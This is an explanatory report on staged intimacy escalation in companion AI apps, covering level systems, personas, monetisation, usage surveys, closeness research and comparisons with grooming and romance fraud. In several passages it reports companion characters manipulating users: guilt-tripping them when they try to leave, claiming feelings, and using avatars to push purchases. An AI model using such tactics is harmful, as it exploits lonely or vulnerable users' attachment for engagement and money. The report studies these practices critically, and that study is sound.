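# Staged intimacy escalation in companion AI: dependence, manipulation and safeguards

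## What is staged intimacy escalation in a companion product?

Companion AI is a conversational system that people design or use for an ongoing personal relationship, such as friendship or romance. In some of these products, the relationship advances in stages. The user begins as a stranger to an AI character and, after enough chatting, becomes its friend, partner or spouse. One example is Lovey-Dovey, a phone app from TainAI. Its App Store listing, *Magical AI Chat Where Dreams Become Reality*, advertises that growing affection turns acquaintances into a couple and then a married pair, with richer conversation as the relationship deepens. One reviewer likes collecting points on the way from stranger to something closer, writing, "It feels like we're really conquering someone." Messages cost an in-app currency called jams. According to other reviewers, a user gets ten free jams a day, enough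 for about two messages in some chat modes, and can earn ten more by watching ten advertisements.

Staged intimacy escalation, as in this app, means moving a relationship towards greater closeness in steps that the product or model helps drive. Someone who confides a little more in a chatbot each week because confiding helps is deepening the relationship alone. It becomes escalation when the product or model also pushes for closeness, whether through a score, a character's script or the model's own replies. The boundary is blurry in practice, since every reply also responds to something the user wrote.

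The definition also covers products without hearts and levels, including general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, which their makers do not sell as companions but some users treat as companions. In *She's Like a Person but Better*, Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) surveyed 204 heavy users of ChatGPT and of Replika, a long-running companion app, and interviewed 30. Some used ChatGPT as an emotional confidant, and some used Replika as a writing assistant.

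### Levels, personas and unscripted conversation

The most visible form of staged intimacy escalation is the level system, a relationship score that rises with use and unlocks new affection, content or features. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) used the same script to test five popular companion apps in November 2025. Linky, Paradot and Replika all tracked the user's "relationship" with a character and unlocked features such as more "intimacy" at new levels. Paradot awarded relationship points, and the testers sometimes jumped a level without explanation. Their sessions were short, so they saw little of what the higher levels contain. Common Sense Media (2026), a US child-safety nonprofit, found relationship levels and clothing that users unlock through "streaks" in the erotic companions of Grok, xAI's chatbot.

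A company can also charge users to move to a more intimate stage. Mozilla's *Replika* (2024), a privacy review, described an app in which users paid to upgrade their status to "Romantic Partner", which unlocked new topics and voice calls. By contrast, The New Girl's *Relationship Status Now Free for All Users* (2026), a January announcement from the developer of a smaller product, said that all users, paying or not, could now see how far their AI romance had progressed.

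A persona can make a companion intimate without a score. It is a written description of a character that the model follows, and its writer can make the character lovesick, jealous or needy from the first message. The relationship then starts at a later stage, before the user has done anything to advance it. Linky has a whole category of "Yandere" characters, who are possessive and obsessive in love. Other set-ups only hint at intimacy. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of intimate role-play with chatbots, describes a set-up that establishes only the characters' sexuality and that the user rooms with them, then invites the user to respond to both facts. The researchers did not feel able to label it intimate, though they thought it strongly suggested that the role-play might become so.

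The third form of escalation arises in conversation without a script. The model invites a bond, for example by claiming to have feelings, telling personal stories or appearing invested in the user. Researchers call this relationship-seeking behaviour. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* reports that one of its researchers asked a chatbot how old it was, and the exchange quickly took on intimate undertones. A persona may have contributed even there, and an outsider often cannot tell. Rauh and colleagues encountered vulnerability and pining early on in all five apps they studied, but could not see the models' instructions.

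Products mix these forms. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) reports that on Nika AI, the companion writes a journal entry about the interaction and its feelings once a conversation passes fifty exchanges. A threshold triggers the entry, as in a level system, but the product presents it to the user as a confession.

### Attachment, heavy use, dependence and manipulation

Arguments about companion AI tend to run four things together. Each can occur without the other three.

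Attachment is a bond in which someone seeks closeness to a particular person or thing, takes comfort from it and is distressed by separation. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas (2026) argues that users of companion apps show all four markers psychologists look for: they stay close to the companion, suffer when they lose it, turn to it when upset, and draw confidence from it to get on with the rest of life. He concedes that the evidence for the last marker is the most tentative. He also argues that attachment can be beneficial and that the aim should not be to prevent it. Attachment doesn't require many hours of use. Manoli and colleagues cite earlier work on Replika in which users still valued the relationship after they began talking less. Someone who chats with a companion for half an hour on Sundays, would grieve if it vanished, and relies on friends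 for the rest of the week is attached to it and nothing more.

Heavy use means a lot of time or frequent sessions. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) reports a March 2026 survey of 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17. Fewer than half of the daily AI users (42%) thought a month without it would be hard. The question covered every kind of AI, including search summaries, and a child who would miss homework help is not in an emotional relationship. Frequent use need not mean much enjoyment either. Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports a later survey of the same age group, in which only 11% of teenage users enjoyed AI "a lot".

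Someone is emotionally dependent on a relationship if they keep relying on it after it stops pleasing or helping them, or if relying on it crowds out other sources of support. For example, someone who has let every friendship lapse might have only a companion app to talk to, and use it for ten minutes a night. The conversations bore them, and they would not notice if the company replaced the character with another. They depend on having a companion, even though they aren't attached to this one, use it little and aren't being manipulated into staying. Compulsive use can also centre on something other than a bond. In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) distinguish addiction to a "pseudosocial companion" from addictions to escapist role-play and to endless questioning. Some users in their material said they got hooked on sexual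 chatbots because they could get exactly the content they wanted.

Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement; accounts differ on whether it must be hidden or intended. It doesn't require a prior relationship. De Freitas describes an audit of five companion platforms, all of which used emotional tactics when a user tried to leave, including guilt ("I exist solely for you, remember?"). Those tactics also increased engagement among people drawn from the general population, not just devoted users. Someone new to an app can feel guilty enough to send another message and still delete the app that evening.

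### How many people this concerns

Nearly all the available figures count use, so they measure exposure rather than dependence. According to Rauh and colleagues, the number of active companion apps grew from 16 in 2022 to 86 in 2024 and 337 in July 2025. Appetizer Mobile (2025), citing the analytics firm Appfigures, specifies that the 337 were apps earning revenue and that 128 of them had appeared that year. User totals are less certain. De Freitas puts Replika at 2.5 million users, while Manoli and colleagues report over 30 million by August 2024, most likely because one figure counts active users and the other counts everyone who ever signed up.

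Time spent on companion apps is also rising. DatingNews, citing the market-research firm Sensor Tower, reports that Americans spent about 580 million hours on them in the first quarter of 2025. It gives the 2026 figure as 705 million, compared with 280 million for dating and social discovery apps. Only 12% of the 18-to-24-year-olds in Sensor Tower's survey had used a companion app in the previous three months, and only a third of those users were looking for companionship. A fairly small group therefore seems to account for many hours of use.

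Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) reports that 72% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had tried an AI companion and about half used one regularly. Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) notes that the survey's definition included ChatGPT and Claude when teenagers used them as companions, so the 72% is not the share who have tried an app like Replika.

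More recent surveys of young people range widely, mostly because they asked different things:

- 16% of teenagers had used a chatbot for casual conversation, according to Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), from a survey in autumn 2025.
- 37% of the AI users aged 9 to 17 in Common Sense Media's March 2026 survey had discussed feelings or personal problems with AI. Only 5% of all the children surveyed would take such problems to a chatbot before a person.
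- Nearly two-thirds of 5,500 students aged 9 to 17 used chatbots both for schoolwork and "as companions, or when they are stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed", in a JED Foundation survey covered by NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026).

The JED figure includes both a child who asks ChatGPT to calm their nerves before a chemistry test and a child who has an AI boyfriend, so it is weak evidence about romance, though it is good evidence that emotional use has become ordinary.

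Adults use general-purpose chatbots more than companion platforms. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026. About half used chatbots and 44% used ChatGPT, while about one in ten or fewer used Character.ai, a platform for chatting with invented characters. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that 10% of adults in the same survey had turned to chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. That 4% represents roughly ten million people. Among adults under 30, one in five reported getting emotional support from chatbots, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). ChatGPT's mobile app alone passed one billion monthly users worldwide in May 2026, according to Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report*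 (2026), so even a rare habit among its users would involve more people than most companion apps have. None of these surveys measured whether users' relationships with chatbots had escalated in stages, or who had driven the escalation.

### How the companies earn money

Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, in-app currency and advertising, and each gives the company a somewhat different financial interest in the user's attachment. Subscription revenue depends on renewals, so the company gains from a relationship the user does not want to end, whether or not they chat for long each day. With in-app currency, the company earns money from individual messages, pictures or gifts. All five apps that Rauh and colleagues tested had an in-app currency, and they note that such currencies obscure how much real money a user has spent and leave "loose change" that draws people back. With advertising,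 the company earns money from each visit. HiWaifu played a full-screen video ad every time the tester opened a chat. Apps can also use the character to sell. Replika placed the companion's avatar behind its subscription screens, and the avatar expressed pleasure when the user bought things for it.

Sensor Tower's analysts, quoted by DatingNews, contrast AI companions with dating apps, which lose a customer after a successful match, while an AI companion "keeps users online longer". De Freitas concludes that companies that earn money from engagement have an incentive to make leaving hard. That seems right, but an incentive does not prove that any particular feature exists for that purpose, and a company can also keep its customers by offering a companion they enjoy. Revenue is still modest. Appfigures expected the 337 apps to take in a little over $120 million in 2025, or around $350,000 each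 on average, though its count leaves out bigger names such as ChatGPT and Grok.

### The two questions

To tell whether staged escalation causes emotional dependence, researchers need to compare similar people who did and did not encounter it. Hours of use cannot establish this, nor can a correlation between chatbot use and distress. Kayla Anderson, who leads research at the JED Foundation, told NPR that the foundation's data cannot show whether AI use worsens students' mental health or whether students already in distress turn to AI.

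Whether staged escalation is manipulative depends on how it influences a person, and the user's happiness or misery doesn't settle the question. Many adults enter these relationships knowingly. The heavy users whom Manoli and colleagues interviewed formed deep attachments while denying that the chatbot had "real" human qualities, and one woman told DatingNews that her relationship with an AI persona had left her "hopeful, content, fulfilled". A user can also become dependent without being manipulated. Lovey-Dovey advertises its stages in the App Store, and someone who understands them and enjoys progressing through them might still come to depend on the character.

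## How does closeness grow between people, and does it grow the same way with an AI?

Human relationships also move in steps, from stranger to acquaintance to friend or partner, so an app that advertises those steps is borrowing a familiar pattern. Psychologists have several theories about what drives this progression, but they developed them for two people who can each be hurt, get bored or leave. It isn't obvious how much of the theories applies when one of the two is a language model.

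### Disclosure and response

In their 1973 social penetration theory, Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor argued that people grow closer through self-disclosure, which means telling each other personal things. Disclosure has breadth (how many subjects they talk about) and depth (how private the talk becomes). New acquaintances stick to a few safe subjects. If that goes well, they add subjects and go further into each, tentatively at first and then more freely, until they hold little back. They continue as long as the rewards, such as sympathy and good company, seem to outweigh the drawbacks, such as embarrassment or the chance that a secret gets out, and they slow down or retreat when the rewards no longer do.

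A companion removes most of these costs. It is available at 3 a.m., it doesn't gossip with the user's friends, and it won't think less of them. If Altman and Taylor are right, users should confide in it sooner and more deeply than they would in a new human friend. *A Longitudinal Study of Self-Disclosure in Human-Chatbot Relationships* (2023) points out that, under the theory, disclosure depends on perceived rewards and costs, and people can misjudge those. Masterson, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *The Imitation of Intimacy*, surveyed 50 people in intimate relationships with chatbots and 100 with human partners. Only the chatbot users brought up privacy unprompted. They saw it as an advantage, and none mentioned the data the company collects.

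Disclosure can also fail to bring people closer, as when someone confesses a fear and the listener shrugs. Harry Reis and Phillip Shaver's 1988 model of intimacy centres on the listener's response. One person reveals something, the other responds, and the first judges whether the response shows understanding, validation and care. If it does, the first person feels closer and is readier to reveal more. Masterson and colleagues describe this as a cycle with "perceived responsiveness" at its core.

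A chatbot that answers every confession at once, at length and with sympathy should do well under this model, because the discloser's impression of the response produces the closeness. But if the sympathy starts to look generic, or the chatbot forgets last week's confession, the user may stop feeling understood even though the replies are as kind as before.

### An experiment in making strangers close

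Aron, Melinat and colleagues, in *The Experimental Generation of Interpersonal Closeness* (1997), paired psychology students who were strangers and had them work through three sets of questions and tasks, spending 15 minutes on each set. Both students responded to every item and took turns going first. The first set included questions about topics such as a perfect day. The second included questions about their most treasured and most terrible memories, and the third about when they had last cried in front of someone and whose death in the family would disturb them most. For some tasks, they complimented each other or made statements beginning with "we". Other pairs spent 45 minutes on small talk, such as the last concert they had seen and whether they preferred digital watches.

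The students then rated their closeness on seven-point scales, one of which showed two circles overlapping to different degrees. The 50 pairs averaged 4.06 after the intimate questions and 3.25 after small talk, a difference of 0.88 standard deviations, which psychologists consider large. In two further experiments, Aron and colleagues found that closeness did not differ overall by whether the partners agreed on important issues, had been led to expect to like each other, or knew that getting close was the goal.

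Strangers who had done the intimate tasks averaged 3.82 on the circles, while another group of students at the same university rated the closest relationship in their lives at 4.65. Aron and colleagues acknowledge that people may use the scale differently in a laboratory. They think the closeness between the strangers felt much like ordinary closeness, but doubt that the procedure produced loyalty, dependence or commitment, which may take longer to develop.

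The experiment is good evidence that a staged procedure can bring strangers closer and isn't inherently sinister. In a later run, 222 students rated their enjoyment at 5.78 out of 7. Seven weeks after one of the experiments, 57% of the pairs the researchers could follow up had talked again and 35% had done something together, though the study had no comparison group to show how many classmates would have done so anyway.

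The Fast Friends experiment is weaker evidence about staging itself. No pair received the intimate questions in a jumbled order, so the result cannot separate the effect of gradual escalation from that of the intimate content. *Closeness and other affiliative outcomes generated from the Fast Friends procedure* notes that few later studies have compared the task with other activities. The experiment was also safer than a companion app because both partners had to answer each question and the session ended after 45 minutes.

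### What holds a relationship together

John Bowlby developed attachment theory to explain the bond between infants and their carers. The theory describes how people behave once a bond exists, and De Freitas's four markers of attachment come from it. A safe haven is someone to turn to when upset, and a secure base is someone who gives a person the confidence to go off and do other things. A parent on a playground bench is both to a toddler, who shows separation distress if the parent disappears.

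An AI companion should make an excellent safe haven. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025), a test of companion-like behaviour in language models, lists three reasons: the companion is always available, its replies seem attuned to the user, and it carries no apparent risk of rejection or betrayed confidences. In a study described in HBS AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions*, a summary of De Freitas's argument, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member. Users of a general-purpose assistant ranked it below their human relationships.

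It is less clear whether a companion also works as a secure base, and this matters for dependence. A secure base is supposed to give people the confidence to engage with the wider world. Someone who feels steadier after talking to a companion and then phones a friend is using it this way, and attachment theory gives no reason to worry about them. De Freitas sees the danger in inconsistency, for example when an update abruptly changes the character. A company can decide to make such a change even after the companion has been available every night for a year.

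The risk probably varies between people. Kaffee and colleagues cite earlier work in which anxiously attached people were more likely to see AI as human-like and to seek validation from it. In Aron and colleagues' study of students, pairs that included a "preoccupied" person, who tends to want more closeness than others offer, ended up about as close as most other pairs but were less satisfied with their closeness. It fell 1.12 points short of what they wanted, compared with 0.70 for securely attached pairs. A companion AI may never limit that wish for closeness the way a human partner eventually does.

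Caryl Rusbult's investment model tries to explain why people stay in relationships. In the model, commitment rises with satisfaction and investment, and falls when the alternatives look good. Investment is everything a person has put into the relationship and would lose by leaving, including time, shared memories and mutual friends. The model can therefore explain why someone stays in a relationship they no longer enjoy, so it comes closer to describing emotional dependence than the other theories do.

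Users of companion AI can easily download a rival app, which should weaken their commitment to the one they have, although a lonely user may see few human alternatives. But their investment in the current app should strengthen that commitment, because most of it would stay behind if they switched. It includes months of conversation, a character that remembers their sister's name, and the levels and outfits they have earned or bought. A level system adds to this investment with each session and displays the total on the screen.

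Ray Djufril, Jessica Frampton and Silvia Knobloch-Westerwick applied theories of human relationships to Replika romances. The title of PsyPost's *New study finds users are marrying and having virtual children with AI* indicates how much some users had invested. Sex and Psychology reports that the sample was 29 people aged 16 to 72. According to The Debrief's *She was and is pregnant with my babies*, all had chosen the romantic setting, and the researchers recruited them through Replika communities on Facebook and Reddit. An imaginary marriage is a shared history that exists nowhere else, which fits Rusbult's investment model. Still, a small group of enthusiasts describing their own commitment cannot show that investment kept them in the relationship.

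### Bonds with chatbots over weeks and months

The early Replika interviews fit social penetration theory fairly well. In *My Chatbot Companion*, Skjuve, Følstad and colleagues (2021) interviewed 18 people who had become friends with the chatbot. These users usually began with superficial chat, out of curiosity, and confided more as their trust grew. The emotional stage began quickly, as one would expect when disclosure seems to carry little risk. The study included only people who had formed a friendship with Replika, so it leaves out those who tried it and stopped using it.

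The same researchers then followed 25 Replika users for 12 weeks. *A longitudinal study of human–chatbot relationships* (2022) reports that the relationships formed gradually and mostly as the theory suggests, but that users varied a lot in when they began to confide and what happened afterwards. Unpredictable events and technical problems held some relationships back or ended them.

Closeness did not grow between people and Mitsuku, an older chatbot that had won a prize for the best social chatbot four times. The communication researchers Marjolijn Antheunis and Emmelyn Croes had more than a hundred people, mostly students, talk to it every other day for three weeks. In *Interview on chatbots* (van Zundert, 2019), they said participants were pleasantly surprised at first but grew less enthusiastic with every conversation. The talk never became more personal. Mitsuku repeated itself, barely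 recalled earlier chats, sometimes gave incomprehensible or inappropriate replies, and kept reminding people that it was a robot.

Reis and Shaver's model easily accounts for this, because people who don't feel understood have little reason to say more. The contrast with Replika has at least two possible explanations, though. Mitsuku was less capable in conversation than today's language models, and researchers had assigned its users to it, whereas the Replika users had gone looking for a companion. Differences between users do seem to matter. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), a 21-day trial, people with a stronger desire for social connection also saw the chatbot as more human-like.

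In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 users of Replika and Character.ai. Users who thought their companion more capable of thinking and acting also tended to see it more as a friend, engage with it more and feel more attached to it. Then 110 of them chatted once a week with a plain chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, instructed to listen and keep its answers short. It had no avatar, backstory or levels. By the fourth week, 84 remained.

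After each chat, participants rated the new chatbot on the same seven-point scales they had used for their own companion. The gaps below show how much lower they rated the new chatbot.

| Rating by Hwang and colleagues' participants | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Intensity of the relationship | 0.92 | 1.17 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Depth of self-disclosure | 0.96 | 1.01 | 0.80 | 0.54 |

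Hwang and colleagues emphasise that the gap closed from the third week on most of their measures, and conclude that companionship can develop quickly even with a generic chatbot. The numbers can also be read less dramatically. Participants began by treating the new chatbot much like the one they had at home, which Hwang and colleagues call a carry-over effect, then cooled in week 2 and warmed up again. By week 4, attachment was roughly back where it had started, and a quarter of the participants, perhaps the less keen ones, had left. The result for depth of disclosure is more interesting, because that gap nearly halved over the month. People told the chatbot more private things as the weeks passed, as Altman and Taylor would expect, although no feature rewarded them for it.

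### Closeness questions with an AI partner

Several researchers have adapted Aron's questions for conversations with AI. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026), 492 German university students spent about 15 minutes writing answers to either eight small-talk questions or eight deeper ones, and read a partner's answer to each. Six people had written the human answers in advance, and PaLM 2, an older Google language model, had written the others while posing as six invented students.

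When participants believed that every partner was human, they felt closer to the AI characters (4.48 on a nine-point version of the circles) than to the real people (3.85) after the deeper questions. With small talk, the difference was not statistically significant. The AI characters used more words about themselves, their emotions and other people, and participants tended to feel closer to partners who did so. This is only a correlation, based on a crude word count and twelve sets of answers.

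Overall, closeness was about the same after the deeper questions (4.17 on average) as after small talk (4.06). This conflicts with Aron's result, although the exchange was a third as long, took place in writing, and had no live partner. Kleinert and colleagues prepared every answer beforehand, so nobody was responding to what the participant had just written. Closeness still rose by about a point on average. Either people need very little responsiveness to feel closer to someone, or they readily imagine it when they believe a person is reading.

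Other students did the deeper task believing that their partner was an AI. They wrote shorter answers and felt less close afterwards, at 3.72 compared with 4.17 for those who believed the partner was human. But their closeness also rose by about a point during the exchange. This matters for companion apps because their users generally know that they are talking to an AI.

*Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments by Alessia Telari, Alessandro Gabbiadini and Paolo Riva in Italy. In the first, 163 people chatted freely for eight minutes with a chatbot that was either warm and empathetic, factual, or left on its default settings. People felt closest to the warm version, and about equally close to the other two. In the second, with 158 people, the chatbot asked either small-talk questions or deeper ones adapted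 from a closeness exercise for strangers. Warmth again had the larger effect. Deeper questions helped only indirectly, by getting people to share more, which gave the chatbot more chances to be supportive.

This suggests that a companion AI doesn't need to ask increasingly intimate questions to make someone feel close to it. A warm manner may be enough in a first conversation. The participants were mostly young adults who talked to the chatbot once, so the experiments provide little evidence on whether escalating in stages matters more over months, when the novelty has worn off and users need a reason to come back.

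Most of this work concerns friendly conversation. In *10 Questions to Fall in Love with ChatGPT*, Szczuka, Mühl and colleagues (2025) moved the task to a matchmaking scenario, where participants rated AI-written answers without knowing their source. How good and how human-like the answers seemed influenced the ratings.

Among people already in intimate relationships, human and AI partners also seem to differ in degree rather than kind. Masterson and colleagues' chatbot users rated their intimacy at 5.70 out of 7, against 6.16 for people with long-distance partners and 6.18 for those with partners nearby. Intimacy predicted satisfaction about equally well in all three groups. Masterson and colleagues admitted only people who said their relationship involved vulnerability and empathy, so these relationships had already worked to some extent. The results show that a bond with a chatbot can resemble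 a human one from the user's side, but not how often it does.

### What the AI partner does not risk

The invented students in Kleinert and colleagues' experiment, played by a language model, confided freely. People hold back on emotional subjects because the listener might react badly or use the information against them. A language model has no reputation to protect and no embarrassing past, which Kleinert and colleagues suggest is one reason its answers were so open. It also gives up nothing to listen. When a friend stays up until two in the morning to hear about a break-up, the lost sleep is part of how you know they care.

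An AI companion may also be unable to refuse. When someone agrees to a second date, it is flattering because they could have declined. A character instructed to adore the user from the first message would express the same adoration to anyone who downloaded the app.

The evidence so far suggests that these absences somewhat affect how a conversation feels. The AI label lowered closeness by about half a point on a nine-point scale, and established chatbot users reported slightly less intimacy than people with human partners. Many users know that the chatbot risks nothing, and some like it for that reason. People can still believe that a relationship is worth less when only one side has anything at stake. Antheunis and Croes spoke to a philosopher who was convinced that technology could never provide empathy or authentic commitment. But that is a claim about what makes a relationship valuable,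 and a companion can comfort someone whether or not the claim is true.

A relationship may move faster with an AI companion that shows no reluctance. Between people, each side's reluctance slows the other down. When a new friend changes the subject, takes a day to reply or says "I'm not ready to talk about that", the other person learns to wait. If a companion welcomes every step, only the user's own hesitation slows things down, and the product may be working against it. Some companions do hold intimacy back, but users can unlock it by chatting more to reach a higher level or by paying.

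## How do people use staged intimacy to exploit others, and how far does the comparison hold?

Some people build closeness in steps so that they can abuse someone or take their money. Critics of companion AI often borrow terms for this and say an app is "grooming" or "love bombing" its users. Whether those terms fit depends on what groomers, fraudsters and abusive partners do, which is less orderly than it appears in the best-known models.

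### Grooming of children

Grooming means building trust and closeness with a person step by step to abuse or exploit them. Rachel O'Connell proposed an early and influential model of online grooming. Her research had taken more than five years, according to the University of Central Lancashire press release *Talking the language of on-line abuse* (2003). She posed as a child in chat rooms and watched how adults approached her. In her model, the adult first makes friends with the child, then deepens the friendship into a relationship, assesses the risk of getting caught, creates a sense of exclusive trust, and finally introduces sex.

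Later researchers often did not find that order. Powell, Casey and Rouse (2021), in *Online child sexual offenders’ language use in real-time chats*, analysed the messages of 38 convicted men who had contacted children aged 13 to 15 through social media. Half of the chats lasted 16 days or less. Most turned sexual quickly, and the men then moved back and forth between sexual requests, flattery, apologies and questions about the child. Twenty of the men wanted immediate gratification and moved on after a few sessions. Only five kept up contact over many sessions, insisted on secrecy and made sophisticated plans to meet. All 38 approached children they did not know, so the study provides little evidence about relatives, teachers and coaches, who have more time and more reason to be patient.

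Victims' accounts do not follow a fixed sequence either. For *Under His Spell* (2014), Whittle, Hamilton-Giachritsis and Beech interviewed eight young people who were 12 to 14 when an abuser first contacted them online. The contact lasted from ten days to 18 months. All six girls in the group had at some point thought of the abuser as a boyfriend. The young people described compliments, help with homework and conversations through the night, but also threats and possessiveness. Those who had become most "enmeshed" were more likely to put up with the bad parts of the relationship. The study included only people whom professionals judged well enough to take part, and eight interviews are too few to show how common these experiences are.

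The main model of in-person grooming, which also has five stages, comes from *Validation of the Sexual Grooming Model of Child Sexual Abusers* (Winters, Jeglic and Kaylor, 2020). The offender chooses a vulnerable child, gains access to the child and isolates them, develops trust, desensitises them to sexual content and touch, and after the abuse works to keep them silent. Winters and colleagues collected 77 possible grooming behaviours from the literature and asked 18 experts how relevant each was, and 42 made the final list. This shows that experts broadly agree on what grooming includes, but not that offenders go through the stages in order.

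Many of the 42 behaviours are also things that kind adults do. All 18 experts endorsed giving the child attention and being affectionate as grooming behaviours. According to *Identification of Red Flag Child Sexual Grooming Behaviors*, 99% of adults who reported sexual abuse in childhood had experienced at least one behaviour on the list. That figure is hard to interpret, because plenty of people who were never abused must also remember an adult who paid them compliments and played games with them. A behaviour is useful as a warning sign only if it is clearly more common where there is abuse.

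### Why grooming looks obvious afterwards

In an experiment reported in *I Knew It All Along* (Winters and Jeglic, 2016), 526 students read about John, a teacher who coached a boys' baseball team, and rated the likelihood that he was a child molester from 0 to 100. The average was 17 when John behaved unremarkably and 31 when he showed grooming behaviours, such as having a boy sit on his lap. A third group read the grooming story with a final paragraph added about John's conviction for abuse. When asked what they would have thought without that paragraph, they put the likelihood at 61.

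Knowing the outcome therefore roughly doubled how suspicious people thought they would have been. *Retrospective Perceptions of Grooming in Same-Sex versus Opposite-Sex Child Sexual Abuse* (2022) found a similar effect. Even the modest foresight in the first experiment may not be reliable. In a follow-up with 393 students, *Stages of Sexual Grooming* (2016), ratings of John did not differ significantly whether the story was harmless, included a single stage of grooming or included all the stages before abuse. *Groomed*, a survey of 865 adults, found parents worse than non-parents at connecting trust-building behaviour with abuse.

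The same bias could distort judgements about companion AI in either direction. Someone who reads a chat log after a user has come to harm will probably find ordinary warmth sinister. A month earlier, they might have seen nothing wrong, even if the conversation was already doing damage.

### Romance fraud

Romance fraudsters invent a lover and then ask for money. For *The Scammers Persuasive Techniques Model*, Whitty (2013) interviewed 20 victims, 16 of whom had lost between £300 and £240,000. The false relationships had lasted from a couple of months to three years. The fraudster usually played someone attractive and successful, such as an army general, declared love very early and moved the conversation away from the dating site. Requests for money came later, and a typical first request was for a plane fare so that the couple could meet. The fraudster then claimed that the lover had been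 in a car accident on the way to the airport and needed help with the hospital bill.

Whitty compares a meeting that almost happened to a near-win in gambling, because it makes paying once more seem worthwhile. Most victims were "chasing the relationship" rather than financial gain.

Whitty's *Anatomy of the Online Dating Romance Scam* divides the crime into five stages: an attractive profile, grooming, requests for money, sexual humiliation of some victims, and the discovery of the fraud. Its evidence is posts from an online support group, interviews with victims and an interview with one officer from the UK's Serious Organised Crime Agency. This leaves out almost everyone who became suspicious after two messages and stopped replying. The victims also knew the outcome of the events they were describing, and John's behaviour looked twice as alarming to people who knew the outcome.

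More is known about how fraudsters organise a newer version, romance-baiting, in which the supposed lover or friend steers the victim towards a fake cryptocurrency investment. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia and five victims. The work has three stages: finding people, building trust and taking the money. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on the first two. Most of the low-level workers interviewed were trafficking survivors. They had worked from scripts, under quotas and threats of violence.

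*Fake it till you make it* (Asyalı et al., 2026) proposes a unified model that connects psychological theories to each stage of these scams. Models like this help organise what victims and insiders report, but they can't show that the steps work because of their order, since nobody has compared the steps in that order with the same flattery and attention in a different one.

### Coercive control and traumatic bonding

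In child grooming and romance fraud, the offender works toward something he or she wants. Two accounts of abusive relationships focus instead on what keeps the victim from leaving.

Evan Stark, a sociologist and forensic social worker, argued in his 2007 book *Coercive Control* that counting assaults misses much of what abused women experience. In his account, an abusive man combines violence with intimidation, isolation and control of everyday matters such as money, clothes and phone calls. The woman loses her freedom even in months when he doesn't hit her. The tactics overlap and the control can continue for years, so this is not a stage model. Stark drew on earlier research with abused women and on his work as an expert in court cases, which were often severe. Researchers still disagree about how to measure coercive control and how far it differs between men and women.

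In 1981, Donald Dutton and Susan Painter published their theory of traumatic bonding to explain why people can remain strongly attached to someone who hurts them. They argued that this attachment forms when one partner has much more power than the other and alternates abuse with kindness. After an assault, an apology and a tender evening bring great relief, which comes from the same person who caused the fear.

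In 1993 they tested the theory with 75 women who had recently left abusive partners. Six months later, the women's attachment had fallen by only about a quarter. The amount of abuse, how intermittent it was and the difference in power together accounted for 55% of the variation in the women's remaining attachment. That is a strong association for this kind of research, but the sample was small and included nobody who had stayed. The women also described the relationships from memory, and someone who misses a former partner may remember more of the good days.

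### Unpredictable rewards, small requests and love bombing

The theory of traumatic bonding draws on research into intermittent reinforcement, the practice of rewarding a behaviour only some of the time. In the 1950s, Charles Ferster and B. F. Skinner studied pigeons that pecked a key for food on different schedules. Behaviour that has been rewarded unpredictably usually persists longer after the rewards stop than behaviour that was rewarded every time. For example, people give up on a broken vending machine after losing a coin or two, but they may keep playing a slot machine all evening.

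This effect fits companion apps imperfectly, though popular writing about them often invokes it. A companion that answers every message kindly is predictable, like the vending machine. If unpredictability keeps people coming back, it must come from something else, such as a surprise jump in level or an occasional reply that feels uncannily perceptive. Companions also differ from an abusive partner who alternates fear and relief, because most companions never frighten the user.

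The foot-in-the-door effect is the tendency to agree to a large request after agreeing to a small one. Whitty lists it among the techniques that earlier researchers found in scams, and attributes it to an urge to remain consistent. Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser demonstrated it in 1966 by telephoning housewives in California. They asked some women to answer a few questions about household soaps. A few days later, they asked these women, and others they had not called before, whether five or six men could spend two hours going through the house to list everything in it. Of the women who had answered the questions, 53% agreed, compared with 22% of the others.

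In their second experiment, the large request was to put a big, ugly "Drive Carefully" sign in the front garden. When this was the first request, 17% agreed, compared with 76% of those who had already accepted a small sign about safe driving.

Later studies rarely produced differences like that. A 1983 meta-analysis by Arthur Beaman and colleagues found that the effect was small at best and that nearly half of the studies showed no effect or the opposite one. James Dillard and colleagues also found a small average effect in 1984. Jerry Burger's 1999 review helps explain the inconsistency. It found that the effect is more likely when people actually carry out the first request, and that it can reverse when the same person immediately asks for something bigger. An app that sells a small gift and then offers an expensive one right away may therefore put buyers off. Most of these experiments,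 however, involved one or two requests from strangers, which is very different from months of conversation with a character someone loves.

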